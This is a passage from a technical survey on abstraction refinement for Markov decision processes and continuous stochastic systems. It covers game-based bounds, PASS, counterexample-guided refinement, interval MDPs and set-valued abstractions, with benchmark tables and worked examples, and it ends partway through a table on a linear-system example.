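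| Model | States in the MDP | Strategy-based: blocks, rounds, time | Value-based: blocks, rounds, time | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 2,092,513 | 1,720, 217, 4,293 s | 855, 128, 3,300 s | 270 s |
| Wireless LAN | 1,295,218 | 5,569, 406, 4,512 s | 3,605, 406, 4,625 s | 90 s |
| CSMA/CD (Ethernet) | 2,221,189 | 3,297, 266, 3,687 s | 3,176, 267, 3,580 s | 134 s |
| FireWire | 84,152 | 7,956, 203, 833 s | 5,572, 2,379, 7,681 s | 25 s |
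| Randomised consensus | 1,257,216 | 9,987, 282, 39,803 s | 4,144, 1,027, 34,133 s | 14,956 s |

The final models are small. For Zeroconf with eight existing devices, raising the number of addresses from 32 to 128 nearly quadrupled the size of the MDP, while the number of blocks under value-based splitting fell slightly, from 883 to 855. For a FireWire model with a shorter transmission delay, value-based splitting automatically produced a model with 910 states, whereas earlier researchers had reached 1,212 through four manual refinement steps and several complex proofs.

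Value-based splitting gave the smaller model in every row of the table, but on FireWire it needed almost twelve times as many rounds and took nine times as long. Progress within a run was also uneven, because the program splits blocks wherever the bounds differ, and many of those splits don't improve the bounds for the initial states. In a five-state example worked by hand, the first bounds on an expected number of steps are 2 and infinity, and the upper bound is still infinite after the first split.

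An abstraction can stay within the permitted error and still give a poor bound on the risk of failure. In the 2006 model of Zeroconf with 8 devices and 64 addresses, the probability of ending up with an address already in use is at most about 0.000013. A gap of 0.0001 in the probability of success is several times larger than that.

PRISM solved every full model faster than the loop did. The largest consensus model took over nine hours with either splitting rule, compared with about four hours in PRISM. One reason is that the prototype first had PRISM build the complete MDP and then grouped its states, repeating the grouping in every round. On Zeroconf, constructing the games took 3,287 of the 3,300 seconds, while splitting blocks and solving the games took only 13, compared with PRISM's 270. But on three of the five families (FireWire, wireless and Ethernet), the loop would have been slower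 than PRISM even if construction had taken no time. On FireWire, solving the games alone took 681 seconds, compared with PRISM's 25.

### Building the game from a program's text

Predicate abstraction avoids building the full MDP by working on the program that describes the system. A predicate is a condition on the program's variables, such as $x\ge 1$, and two states belong to the same block if they satisfy the same predicates. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once, finds the possible moves between blocks without listing the concrete states. Kattenbelt used this approach for C programs, and Wachter and Zhang used it in a tool called PASS for programs in a variant of PRISM's input language.

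Refinement now means adding predicates. In Wachter and Zhang's example, a program first sets a counter $x$ to either 1000 or 2. It then repeats a step that lowers $x$ by one with probability 0.3 and otherwise fails. The program succeeds if $x$ reaches zero. The best policy chooses 2 and succeeds with probability $0.3^2=0.09$.

| Predicates about $x$ | Bounds on the maximum |
|---|---|
| $x\ge1$ | [0, 0.3] |
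| $x\ge1$, $x\ge2$ | [0, 0.09] |
| $x\ge1$, $x\ge2$, $x\ge3$ | [0.09, 0.09] |

At first, 1000 and 2 fall into the same block, $x\ge1$. For the upper bound, player 1 picks $x=1$, from which one lucky step leads to success. For the lower bound, player 1 picks a larger number every time, so the counter never reaches zero. The two choices differ in whether $x\ge1$ still holds after the step. PASS separates them by computing which states satisfy $x\ge1$ after subtracting one, and adds the result, $x\ge2$, as a new predicate. The next round adds $x\ge3$ in the same way.

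The last partition still gives loose bounds of 0 and 0.027 for the block $x\ge3$, which contains 1000. The refinement loop stops anyway, without following the long countdown, because even 0.027 is worse than the 0.09 available from $x=2$. Each positive value of $x$ has a different probability of success, $0.3^x$, so the program has infinitely many bisimulation classes. Having finitely many classes guarantees that the loop ends, but this example shows that it can also end when there are infinitely many.

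Automatically generated predicates can also miss a simple pattern. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) gives a short program on which PASS went through a loop 100 times, whatever refinement options the user chose, because it failed to find the loop's invariant, a condition that holds on every iteration and would have settled the question at once. The paper extends the game's bounds to other ways of describing sets of states. Using only a range of values for each variable, it obtained good bounds on a related program with a random choice inside a loop. The paper adds that programs on which predicates succeed and ranges fail are easy to find.

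### Menu-based games

The state-first game takes a lot of computation to construct from a program. Each of player 1's moves represents all the choices available in some concrete state, so the tool has to determine which combinations of commands and outcomes can occur together in one state. With $k$ different lifted distributions, there may be up to $2^k$ such combinations.

Wachter and Zhang let the controller move first, as in Hahn and colleagues' environment abstraction. The controller picks a command from a menu of those available somewhere in the block, and the opponent then picks a concrete state. A tool can process each command separately, and a block needs only one vertex per command. Wachter and Zhang call this parallel abstraction, and later papers call it menu-based. A command that is unavailable in the chosen state again counts as the worst outcome for the controller. When this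 causes the gap, the tool adds the condition under which the command is available as a new predicate.

The lower bound on the minimum and the upper bound on the maximum are as tight as in the state-first game, because both players have the same goal and so the order of their moves makes no difference. The other two bounds can be looser, as in the earlier example where action $a$ suits one state and $b$ the other. A designer may therefore need more blocks to reach the same precision, but each game takes less work to build.

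Braitling, Ferrer Fioriti and colleagues (2014), in *MeGARA*, extended the idea to Markov automata, which combine choices of action with random waiting times. They use menus in states that have actions and the older construction in states that only wait. They also changed the refinement in two ways. Removing one pair of conflicting picks often leaves other states that cause nearly the same conflict in the next round, so their method uses a distance between distributions to decide which states to group. A coarse partition gives wide bounds at any numerical precision, so the method starts with low precision and raises it in later rounds.

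With a permitted error of 0.01, their tool reduced one model of a processor grid from 2,508 states to 13 and cut the calculation time from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 57 seconds. For a different target set in the same model, it needed 394 states and took eight minutes, longer than the direct calculation. All the reductions to 13 states or fewer were for events whose probability was 1.000 to three decimals. When the probability was clearly below 1, the final models had hundreds or thousands of states, and the tool either saved a modest amount of time or took longer than the direct calculation.

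### Refinement guided by counterexamples

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an older form of refinement, starts with a claim to prove or refute. For systems without probabilities, the abstraction allows every run of the original system and usually some extra ones, so if no run of the abstraction breaks the claim, the claim is true of the original. Otherwise, the model checker returns a run that breaks the claim, and a second check determines whether the original system can follow that run. If it can, the claim is false. If it can't, the program splits the block where the original can no longer follow the run, then checks the claim again on the refined abstraction.

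A single run does not refute a claim about probability. Consider the false claim that the machine from the earlier examples fails with probability at most 0.2 when it makes only careful attempts. The true probability is 0.25, but the run that fails at the first attempt has probability 0.1, and those that fail at the second, third and fourth have probabilities 0.06, 0.036 and 0.0216. Their sum exceeds 0.2 only when all four are included. If the claim is that the probability is strictly below 0.25, no finite set of runs refutes it, because every finite sum stays below 0.25.

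An alternative is to fix a policy that breaks the claim and present the resulting Markov chain, which represents infinitely many runs. This works for a single upper limit on a reachability probability, but not for every claim in PCTL. Suppose the claim is that either the machine fails with probability at most 0.4 under every policy, or it finishes with probability at most 0.7 under every policy. The claim is false, since a risky attempt fails with probability 0.5 and a machine that is always careful finishes with probability 0.75. But no single policy breaks both limits, because its probabilities of failing and finishing would add up to more than 1.

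Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that sets of runs, tree-shaped models and Markov chains are inadequate as counterexamples for the safety part of PCTL. Their counterexample is instead a pair $(\mathcal E,\mathcal R)$, where $\mathcal E$ is a small MDP that violates the property and $\mathcal R$ is a simulation relation that matches the states of $\mathcal E$ with abstract states that can simulate them. For every move in $\mathcal E$, the abstract model has a move that gives at least as much probability to the matching states. Finding the smallest such MDP is NP-complete, but finding a minimal one, where removing any state or transition would lose the violation, takes polynomial time.

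To check a counterexample, the program tests whether the original system can simulate $\mathcal E$, matching each state of $\mathcal E$ only with concrete states from the blocks that the relation $\mathcal R$ has already assigned to it. If such a simulation exists, the claim is false. Otherwise, the violation came from the grouping, and the program splits blocks to separate the concrete states that can follow $\mathcal E$ from those that cannot. Chadha and Viswanathan did not implement the method, so there are no run times to compare.

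Counterexample-guided refinement differs most clearly from the quantitative loop when a user stops early. The game returns a valid interval after every round, and for the counter program the first interval is [0, 0.3]. At that point, a counterexample-guided method that is trying to prove that the maximum probability is at most 0.1 has neither proved nor refuted the claim. Its abstraction contains a run that reaches zero in one step with probability 0.3, but the original program cannot follow that run from 2 or from 1000. The user has an upper bound of 0.3 but no useful lower bound, so they can't tell how much of the 0.3 is due to the grouping. After the second round the upper bound is 0.09, which proves the claim with either method.

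However, counterexamples can refute a false claim sooner. If the claim is that the maximum is at most 0.05, the second round produces the run from 2 to 1 to 0. The original program can follow this run, and its probability of 0.09 refutes the claim. The game's interval after that round is [0, 0.09], which still includes values below 0.05, so the game needs a third round to refute the claim.

Version 1.0 of the tool PASS refined its model using counterexamples, while version 2.0 uses menu-based games. On eight test problems, version 2.0 always brought the gap between its lower and upper bounds below one millionth. Version 1.0 found correct upper bounds on four of them but only the trivial lower bound of 0, and on a fifth its lower bound was 90% too low and its upper bound 45% too high. Version 2.0 was also faster on seven of the eight. Wachter and Zhang attribute this to the pair of bounds,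 which lets the tool concentrate on the imprecise parts of the model. Counterexamples are still useful because, unlike bounds, they show an engineer how the system can go wrong.

### Refinement without merging states

A block-level model can be too coarse for finding a policy even when its bounds are good, because states in one block may need different actions. De Alfaro and Roy's magnifying-lens abstraction runs value iteration on the concrete states of one block at a time and stores only the lowest and highest values for each block. This saves memory, but the program must still visit every state. Kattenbelt and colleagues discuss the method as an alternative to game-based abstraction.

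*Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) presents SHARP, a method that keeps a value and an action for every concrete state. SHARP divides the MDP into blocks and solves each as a small MDP, holding fixed the values of neighbouring states outside the block. When those outside values change by more than a set threshold, it solves the block again. It splits a block if its values vary too much, up to a maximum depth. SHARP is designed to save time, and it produces a policy with approximate values but not the lower and upper bounds that a game abstraction gives.

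SHARP has an error bound instead. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance for solving each block, and $\eta$ the largest difference between an outside value used in a block's last solution and its final value. If every action ends the run, in the goal or in failure, with probability at least $\alpha$ at each step, then the error in the maximum reachability probability is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon+\eta}{\alpha}.$$

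In the experiments on warehouse robots, $\alpha$ is 0.0005 and the threshold allows $\eta$ to be as large as 0.001. The formula then gives an error bound of up to 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. A threshold of one millionth would reduce the bound to 0.004. The measured errors were far smaller than the theorem guarantees. On a 512 by 512 grid, the reachability probabilities differed from PRISM's by less than one millionth.

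On warehouse models with about a million states, SHARP ranged from no faster than PRISM's comparable engine to about 1.8 times as fast. It used 17 to 20 gigabytes of memory, while PRISM used 5 to 7. On a model of 16 tasks done in sequence, SHARP was almost twice as fast as PRISM. On four protocol models, including versions of Zeroconf, FireWire and the consensus protocol, it was between 5 and 112 times slower. Evangelidis and colleagues explain that the blocks of a protocol depend heavily on one another, so a change in one forces the program to solve many others again.

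Refinement contributed little to the speed. In a test of 14 settings on a large warehouse, the fastest divided the grid into 64 blocks at the start and never split them. Splitting helped when the researchers deliberately used a badly placed grid of nine blocks and limited the number of iterations. In that case, splitting to a depth of three reduced the error in the policy's value from 21.6% to 0.04%.

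## How is a continuous system turned into a finite model with sound bounds?

Refinement, as described so far, starts from a list of states or from the text of a program. A car or a heating system comes with neither. Engineers usually describe such a system by an equation for its next state,

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,w_t),$$

where $x_t$ is a vector of real numbers, $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is random noise with a known distribution, independent from step to step. For any set $B$ of states, the equation determines $T(B\mid x,u)$, the probability that the next state lies in $B$.

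To build a finite model, the engineer divides a bounded region of the state space into cells, usually small boxes, and treats everything outside the region as one unsafe state. A cell counts as part of the goal only if all of it lies in the goal, and it counts as unsafe if any of it is unsafe. The transition probabilities vary from point to point within a cell.

Consider a system on a line whose next state is the current state $x$ plus noise that is uniform on $[-0.5,0.5]$. The current cell is $[0,0.2]$ and the target is $[0.4,1]$. The next state is uniform on $[x-0.5,x+0.5]$, which overlaps the target from 0.4 to $x+0.5$, so the probability of hitting the target is $x+0.1$. This probability rises from 0.1 at the left end of the cell to 0.3 at the right end.

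### A grid with a separate error term

The simplest method picks one point in each cell, such as the centre, and uses its probabilities for the whole cell. In the example, the system would then hit the target from anywhere in the cell with probability 0.2. The result is an ordinary MDP, which any model checker can solve, but the answer is only approximate and needs an error bound.

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, present a tool that computes such a bound. They take the basic construction from a 2010 paper by Abate, Katoen, Lygeros and Prandini on stochastic hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. The bound requires the next state to have a probability density $t(x'\mid x)$ that changes gradually with $x$. Formally, there must be a Lipschitz constant $h$ such that $|t(x'\mid x)-t(x'\mid z)|\le h\lVert x-z\rVert$ for all $x$,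 $z$ and $x'$. If no cell has a diameter above $\delta$ and the whole region $S$ has volume $\mathcal L(S)$, then for any set $B$ and any two points $x$ and $z$ in the same cell,

$$|T(B\mid x)-T(B\mid z)|\le\int_S|t(x'\mid x)-t(x'\mid z)|\,dx'\le h\,\delta\,\mathcal L(S).$$

Each step can add an error of up to $h\,\delta\,\mathcal L(S)$, so over $N$ steps the computed probability is off by at most $N\,h\,\delta\,\mathcal L(S)$. If the actions are also continuous, the tool has to divide them into cells too, which adds a similar term to the bound.

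The bound is often very loose. Suppose the system must stay in $[0,1]$ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, which makes the constant $h$ about 6.05. With 100 cells of width 0.01, the error bound is about 0.06 per step and 0.6 over ten steps, and it exceeds 1 from the seventeenth step on. Reducing the ten-step bound to 0.01 would take about 6,000 cells, even though the system is one-dimensional. The probability of moving into any given set differs by at most 0.02 between two starting points that are 0.01 apart. The per-step bound is three times as large because it applies the steepest slope of the density everywhere in the region.

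Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015), in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, also object that a conservative error bound forces the engineer to use more cells than the desired precision needs. FAUST² reduces this problem by computing a separate constant $h(i,j)$ for each pair of cells and splitting cells where the local error is largest. But it cannot handle the line example, because the density of uniform noise jumps at its edges and so has no Lipschitz constant.

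The method is still in use. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, gives the same product of horizon, cell size, Lipschitz constant and volume. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) also replaces every state by the centre of its cell, but handles the error by making the controller keep an extra distance from the constraints.

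### Putting the error into the model

Lahijanian and colleagues instead keep the whole range of probabilities. Their model is an interval MDP (IMDP), which gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition:

$$\check P(s,a,s')=\min_{x\in s}T(s'\mid x,a),\qquad \hat P(s,a,s')=\max_{x\in s}T(s'\mid x,a).$$

In the line example, the probability of moving from the cell to the target lies in the interval $[0.1,0.3]$. Halving the cell gives $[0.1,0.2]$ for the left half and $[0.2,0.3]$ for the right half. Each new interval is half as wide, but the final bounds do not always converge to the true value as the cells shrink.

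The ambiguity set $\Gamma_{s,a}$ contains every probability distribution over the cells that respects all the intervals for cell $s$ and action $a$. For at least one distribution to fit, the lower limits must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, a condition that *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) includes in its definition of an IMDP. Intervals computed from a known equation meet it automatically. (If an engineer estimates them from samples instead, they hold only with some level of confidence.)

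An IMDP can be read as a family of ordinary models, in which the unknown probabilities are fixed once, before the run. It can also be read as a model in which an adversary picks a new distribution from the ambiguity set at every step. Lahijanian and colleagues use the second reading, which suits a grid because the system can be at a different point of the cell on each visit.

The limits are harder to compute for some equations than for others. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) obtains the exact minimum and maximum for systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise by solving convex optimisation problems, for which fast and reliable algorithms exist.

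*StocHy* (Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate, 2019) compares both treatments of grid error on the same problem, which is whether the temperature and carbon dioxide level in a room stay within set limits for 45 minutes. The model divides this time into three steps. The table gives the largest error over all cells, with errors above 1 recorded as 1.

| Cells | Separate error term | Intervals | Time, separate term | Time, intervals |
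|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1 | 0.236 | 51 s | 87 s |
| 2,304 | 1 | 0.121 | 166 s | 1,553 s |
| 4,225 | 0.900 | 0.089 | 3,314 s | 4,855 s |

On the same grid, intervals took longer to compute than a separate error term. But 576 cells with intervals gave a far better result than 4,225 cells with a separate error term, in a fortieth of the time. Intervals also work for tasks without a time limit, where a separate error term that grows with every step would eventually exceed 1.

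### Robust value iteration

To solve an IMDP, ordinary value iteration needs one more operation, which finds the worst distribution in each ambiguity set. Let $p_k(s)$ be the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal from cell $s$ within $k$ steps without entering an unsafe cell. It is always 1 for goal cells and 0 for unsafe ones. For the other cells, $p_0(s)=0$ and

$$p_{k+1}(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{\gamma\in\Gamma_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}\gamma(s')\,p_k(s').$$

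The controller moves first and observes only the cell, as in the menu-based games of Wachter and Zhang. It can therefore be implemented as a table with one action per cell, or one per cell and number of remaining steps if there is a time limit.

The minimum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a greedy method finds it exactly. It first gives every successor its lower limit. Then it assigns the remaining probability in order of increasing value, filling each successor to its upper limit before moving to the next. For the maximum, it uses decreasing order.

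Suppose a cell has three successors, $A$, $B$ and $C$, with the following intervals:

| Successor | Value | Interval | Worst distribution | Best distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.5 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $B$ | 0 | [0.3, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $C$ | 1 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected value | | | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The lower limits add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of the probability to assign. For the worst case, $B$ gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit, and $A$ gets the other 0.2. For the best case, $C$ gets 0.2 first and $A$ again gets the rest.

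Replacing "min" with "max" in the recursion gives an upper bound. If the actions stay fixed at those of the robust controller, the bound applies only to that controller. If the recursion also maximises over the actions, the bound applies to the best possible controller too, so a small gap between the upper and lower bounds shows that no controller can do much better than the robust one.

A user can safely stop the lower recursion early, but for tasks with no time limit, the upper recursion has the same stopping problem as ordinary value iteration. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) uses interval iteration for these tasks.

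### Why the bounds are sound

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, state the condition that makes these bounds valid. For a concrete state $x$ and an action $a$, the lifted distribution gives each cell $s'$ the probability $T(s'\mid x,a)$. An abstraction is sound if, for every safe cell $s$, every $x$ in $s$ and every action $a$,

$$T(\,\cdot\mid x,a)\in\Gamma_{s,a}.$$

Once the system enters the unsafe set, the model must also keep it there. The ambiguity set may contain extra distributions, which make the bounds looser but not wrong. A grid of centre points generally leaves out some of the required distributions because it keeps only one per cell and action, so it needs the separate error term.

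The proof that soundness is enough goes step by step. Let $q_k(x)$ be the true probability that the controller reaches the goal safely from $x$ within $k$ steps, and suppose that $q_k(x')\ge p_k(s')$ for every point $x'$ of every cell $s'$. If the controller's next action in $s$ is $a$, then for every $x$ in $s$,

$$q_{k+1}(x)\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}T(s'\mid x,a)\,p_k(s')\ \ge\ \min_{\gamma\in\Gamma_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}\gamma(s')\,p_k(s')\ =\ p_{k+1}(s).$$

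The first inequality replaces the true probability at each next state with the guaranteed value of its cell. The second holds because the minimum is taken over a set of distributions that includes the true lifted distribution. The bound therefore holds for every starting point in the cell.

### What intervals lose

The intervals for $A$, $B$ and $C$ could come from a cell whose points have only two different lifted distributions, $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ and $(0.2,0.5,0.3)$. Both have an expected value of exactly 0.4:

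$$0.6\times0.5+0.1\times1=0.4,\qquad 0.2\times0.5+0.3\times1=0.4.$$

Yet the IMDP gives anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The adversary gets 0.3 by combining the highest probability of $B$ with the lowest probability of $C$. No point in the cell has both, since $C$ has probability 0.3 wherever $B$ has 0.5. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) attributes the excessive size of such ambiguity sets to treating each successor separately.

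With only two successors, the intervals allow no extra distributions, because one probability determines the other. In the line example, the target has the interval $[0.1,0.3]$ and everything else has $[0.7,0.9]$, and every distribution within these limits occurs at some point in the cell. With three or more successors, the adversary can usually choose combinations of probabilities that don't occur at any point in the cell.

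### Set-valued abstractions

Gracia and Lahijanian recover some of the lost information by dividing up the noise as well as the state space. Each slice $c$ of the noise has a known probability $P_W(c)$. For each cell $s$, action $a$ and slice $c$, a program computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from a point in $s$ under $a$ with noise in $c$. Let $q_{s,a,c}$ be the set of cells that this reachable set touches. In a set-valued MDP, slice $c$ occurs with probability exactly $P_W(c)$, and the adversary then picks any cell in $q_{s,a,c}$.

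The inner step of robust value iteration becomes a sum of simple searches:

$$\min_{\gamma\in\Gamma_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}\gamma(s')\,p_k(s')=\sum_c P_W(c)\,\min_{s'\in q_{s,a,c}}p_k(s').$$

The same reachable sets can also give probability intervals, which is useful for nonlinear systems where the exact minimum and maximum are hard to find. The lower limit for a successor is the total probability of the slices whose reachable set lies entirely inside it, and the upper limit is the total probability of the slices whose reachable set touches it.

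An example from their paper shows what the set-valued model adds. The noise has five slices of probability 1/5 each, and there are six cells in a row. The first slice leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No reachable set fits inside one cell, so the lower limit on every cell's probability is 0. The intervals therefore allow the distribution $(1/5,2/5,2/5,0,0,0)$, although the real system lands in cell 5 or 6 with probability at least 1/5. If those two cells are worth 1 and the others 0, the interval model guarantees an expected value of only 0, while the set-valued model guarantees 0.2.

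Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued ambiguity set is contained in the interval ambiguity set. If a slice's reachable set fits inside a successor, the set-valued adversary must send the whole slice there, so the lower limit holds. If the reachable set does not overlap a successor, the adversary cannot send any of the slice there, so the upper limit holds.

This comparison applies to intervals computed from the same reachable sets and noise slices, and exact intervals can be tighter. If we cut the noise in the line example into five equal slices, the top slice leads from the cell into $[0.3,0.7]$ and the next one into $[0.1,0.5]$. Both ranges extend beyond the target, so both kinds of model give a probability interval of $[0,0.4]$, while the exact interval is $[0.1,0.3]$. With ten slices, both give the exact interval.

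The set-valued model does not close the gap in the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$ either. At best, a fifth of the noise leads to $A$ from one kind of point and to $B$ from the other, and another fifth leads to $A$ or $C$, again depending on the kind of point. The adversary chooses separately for each fifth, so it can send the first to $B$ and the second to $A$, which again gives 0.3.

Even so, the measured improvement is large. Gracia and Lahijanian tested two unicycle models of a wheeled robot and one model of room heating. The gap in the table is the difference between the upper and lower bounds, averaged over the cells outside the goal and the unsafe set. Each pair of numbers gives the result for intervals first, then for the set-valued model.

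| System | States | Average gap | Minutes to compute controller and bounds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 0.048 / 0.020 | 16.9 / 4.5 | 0.58 / 0.21 |
| Unicycle, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 0.497 / 0.260 | 6.8 / 24.4 | 0.55 / 0.96 |
| Heating, 4 rooms (fixed controller) | 20,737 | 0.150 / 0.021 | 1.1 / 6.8 | 0.20 / 0.54 |

The set-valued model gave the tighter bounds in every experiment. It was faster and smaller on the two-dimensional robot, but slower and larger on the other two systems in the table, where neighbouring slices share many successor cells. All the programs ran in MATLAB on a single processor thread, so the times are a poor guide to the speed of optimised tools, which so far exist only for interval models.

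Gracia and Lahijanian also put intervals on groups of cells as well as on single cells. This gave bounds between the other two, but each step required linear programming, and two of the three runs on the three-dimensional robot exceeded the six-hour limit.

Even the better bounds can be far below a controller's success rate in simulation. On the three-dimensional robot, the set-valued controller succeeded in 90.9% of simulated runs, while its average guaranteed probability of success was 0.707. The interval controller succeeded in 88.0% of runs with a guarantee of 0.479. With the noise divided into 37 slices instead of 101, the interval guarantee fell to 0.048, although the controller still succeeded in 86.6% of runs.

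### Carrying the controller back to the real system

The proof above applies when the controller looks up its action by cell, each abstract action stands for one real input, and the equation is fully known. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) proves a more general result that also covers systems with unknown parameters, such as a drag coefficient known only to lie between 0.8 and 0.9.

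They compare the real system and the finite model one step at a time. Start from a real state and its matching cell, which must have the same labels, for example "goal" or "unsafe". A probabilistic alternating simulation exists if the following works for every such pair:

1. For every action in the finite model,
2. there is a real input such that,
3. for every value of the real system's unknown parameters,
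4. the adversary in the finite model has a choice that makes the two next-state distributions match.

For a grid, two distributions match if the abstract one gives each cell exactly the probability that the real system has of entering it. If all parameters are known, the third line drops out and the fourth says that the lifted distribution belongs to the ambiguity set, which is the soundness condition. (The starting distributions must match too.)

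The second line specifies how to translate an abstract action into a real input. The set of inputs that work is called the interface. Badings and Abate prove that a controller that always picks an input from the interface satisfies any requirement on the sequence of labels with at least the probability guaranteed in the finite model. This holds because the abstract adversary can copy any behavior of the real parameters, so the worst case in the model is at least as bad as the real one.

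The theorem allows the parameters to change at every step. This is pessimistic when the parameters are unknown but constant, though a model that held them constant would be much harder to solve.

In one experiment, a car with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed has to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. The grid has 40 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 320,000 cells. With known steering and drag coefficients, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.996. If each coefficient may lie between 0.8 and 0.9, the guarantee falls only to 0.995, but the number of transitions rises from 205 million to 354 million. With a range from 0.7 to 1.0, the model becomes too loose to give a useful guarantee. All 10,000 simulations with both true coefficients at 0.85 succeeded.

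The interface can also leave some choice of input open. Riccardi and colleagues let each abstract action represent a ball of real inputs, and their guarantee holds whichever input in the ball the controller uses. While the system runs, a second program can then choose among these inputs to serve another aim, such as saving energy.

### Tasks with several stages

Robust value iteration computes the probability of reaching a goal, but many tasks have several stages. A delivery robot may have to visit a depot and then a customer without ever entering a restricted area. The current cell doesn't show whether the robot has been to the depot, so the model needs memory.

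*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) describes the standard solution for tasks written in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for requirements that a run can fulfil in finitely many steps. A program translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a finite machine that changes state according to the labels of the states the run visits. The automaton for the delivery robot needs four states: "start", "depot visited", "done" and "failed".

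The product model combines the two. Its states are pairs $(s,z)$ of a cell and an automaton state. When the system moves to cell $s'$, the automaton moves to $\delta(z,L(s'))$, where $L(s')$ is the label of the new cell and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule. Each distribution $\gamma$ in the original ambiguity set carries over as

$$\gamma'\big(s',\delta(z,L(s'))\big)=\gamma(s').$$

The automaton is deterministic, so the product has no more randomness than the original model and gives the adversary no new choices. A run completes the delivery exactly when the product reaches a pair whose automaton state is "done". Computing the probability of delivery is therefore an ordinary reachability problem, and the bounds apply unchanged.

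The controller has to remember the automaton state because the right action in a given cell may differ before and after the visit to the depot. The product has one copy of the grid for each automaton state, so the delivery task would turn 320,000 cells into as many as 1.28 million cell-state pairs. Riccardi and colleagues note that the same method can handle a deadline, using an automaton that counts the steps.

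### Growth with dimension

The main limit on all these methods is the number of cells. A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions, a million in three, 100 million in four (as for the cart-pole) and a trillion in six.

The heating experiments in *Beyond Interval MDPs* show the growth at a modest resolution of 12 cells per axis. The number of states was 145 for two rooms, 1,729 for three and 20,737 for four. Each added room increased the memory for the set-valued model more than a hundredfold, because the noise also has more dimensions to divide. The average gap of the interval model grew from 0.031 to 0.066 and then 0.150, while that of the set-valued model grew only from 0.013 to 0.015 and then 0.021.

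Badings and Abate's car example, with four dimensions and up to 354 million transitions, is among the largest with a detailed grid. Building and solving the larger version took about 24 minutes on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. IMPaCT builds interval models in parallel to handle larger systems, but the number of cells still grows just as fast with dimension. In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti store separate bounds for each coordinate, which is possible when the transition probabilities are products of one factor per coordinate. With 100 cells per axis in three dimensions, this requires at most 300 intervals for each cell and action instead of a million.

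Some papers report results in many more dimensions. Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate verified a system with 12 continuous variables in just under six hours, using only 8,190 states, or about two cells per axis. The largest error was about 0.00000005. But they were computing the probability that the state stays within a box forever, which is 0 in any number of dimensions because the Gaussian noise can push the state out at every step with at least some fixed positive probability. They attribute the small error partly to the system's tendency to move back towards the centre. Such a coarse grid would be much less precise for a task whose outcome depends on where in the box the system is, such as steering a car around an obstacle.

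## Does refining a continuous system always lead to the true answer?

Refining a continuous system does not always lead to the true answer. On a finite MDP, repeated splitting ends with exact bounds, at worst when every state has its own block. A continuous system has no final partition, because its cells can always be split further. Refinement may still answer the user's question after a few rounds, or bring the bounds as close together as the user wants, but it can also stop improving the bounds or even make them worse. The outcome depends on the kind of finite model and on what the user wants to know. Some users only need to know from which initial states a controller can meet a requirement with probability 1, while others need the highest probability of meeting it.

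### Success with probability 1

Svoreňová, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement*, answer the yes-or-no question for linear systems of the form

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t.$$

The states $x_t$, inputs $u_t$ and noise $w_t$ each lie in a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides such as an interval, a polygon or a box. The method uses the range of possible noise values but not their probabilities. If a controller can repeat an attempt forever, and each attempt succeeds with at least some fixed positive probability, it eventually succeeds with probability 1, however small that fixed probability is.

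The requirements are formulas of GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic. Such a formula can specify that a robot must eventually reach a region, or that it must keep returning to a depot as long as orders keep arriving.

A one-dimensional version of an example from the paper shows how the method works. A position lies between 0 and 4. At each step the controller adds any number from −1 to 1, and the noise adds a number from −0.1 to 0.1. The task is to reach 2 or more without leaving the range. Every starting position allows this with probability 1, because a controller that keeps adding 1 gains at least 0.9 per step and arrives within three steps. The program doesn't know this yet. It starts with two cells, $[0,2]$ and the goal $[2,4]$, and uses operations on polytopes to find out which positions can lead where:

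| Operation | What it looks for | Positions found in [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | Some input may lead to the goal | Above 0.9 |
| Robust predecessor | Some input is certain to lead to the goal | 1.1 and above |
| Attractor | Every input may lead to the goal | None |
| Robust attractor for inputs 0.55 to 1 | Each of these inputs is certain to lead to the goal | 1.55 and above |

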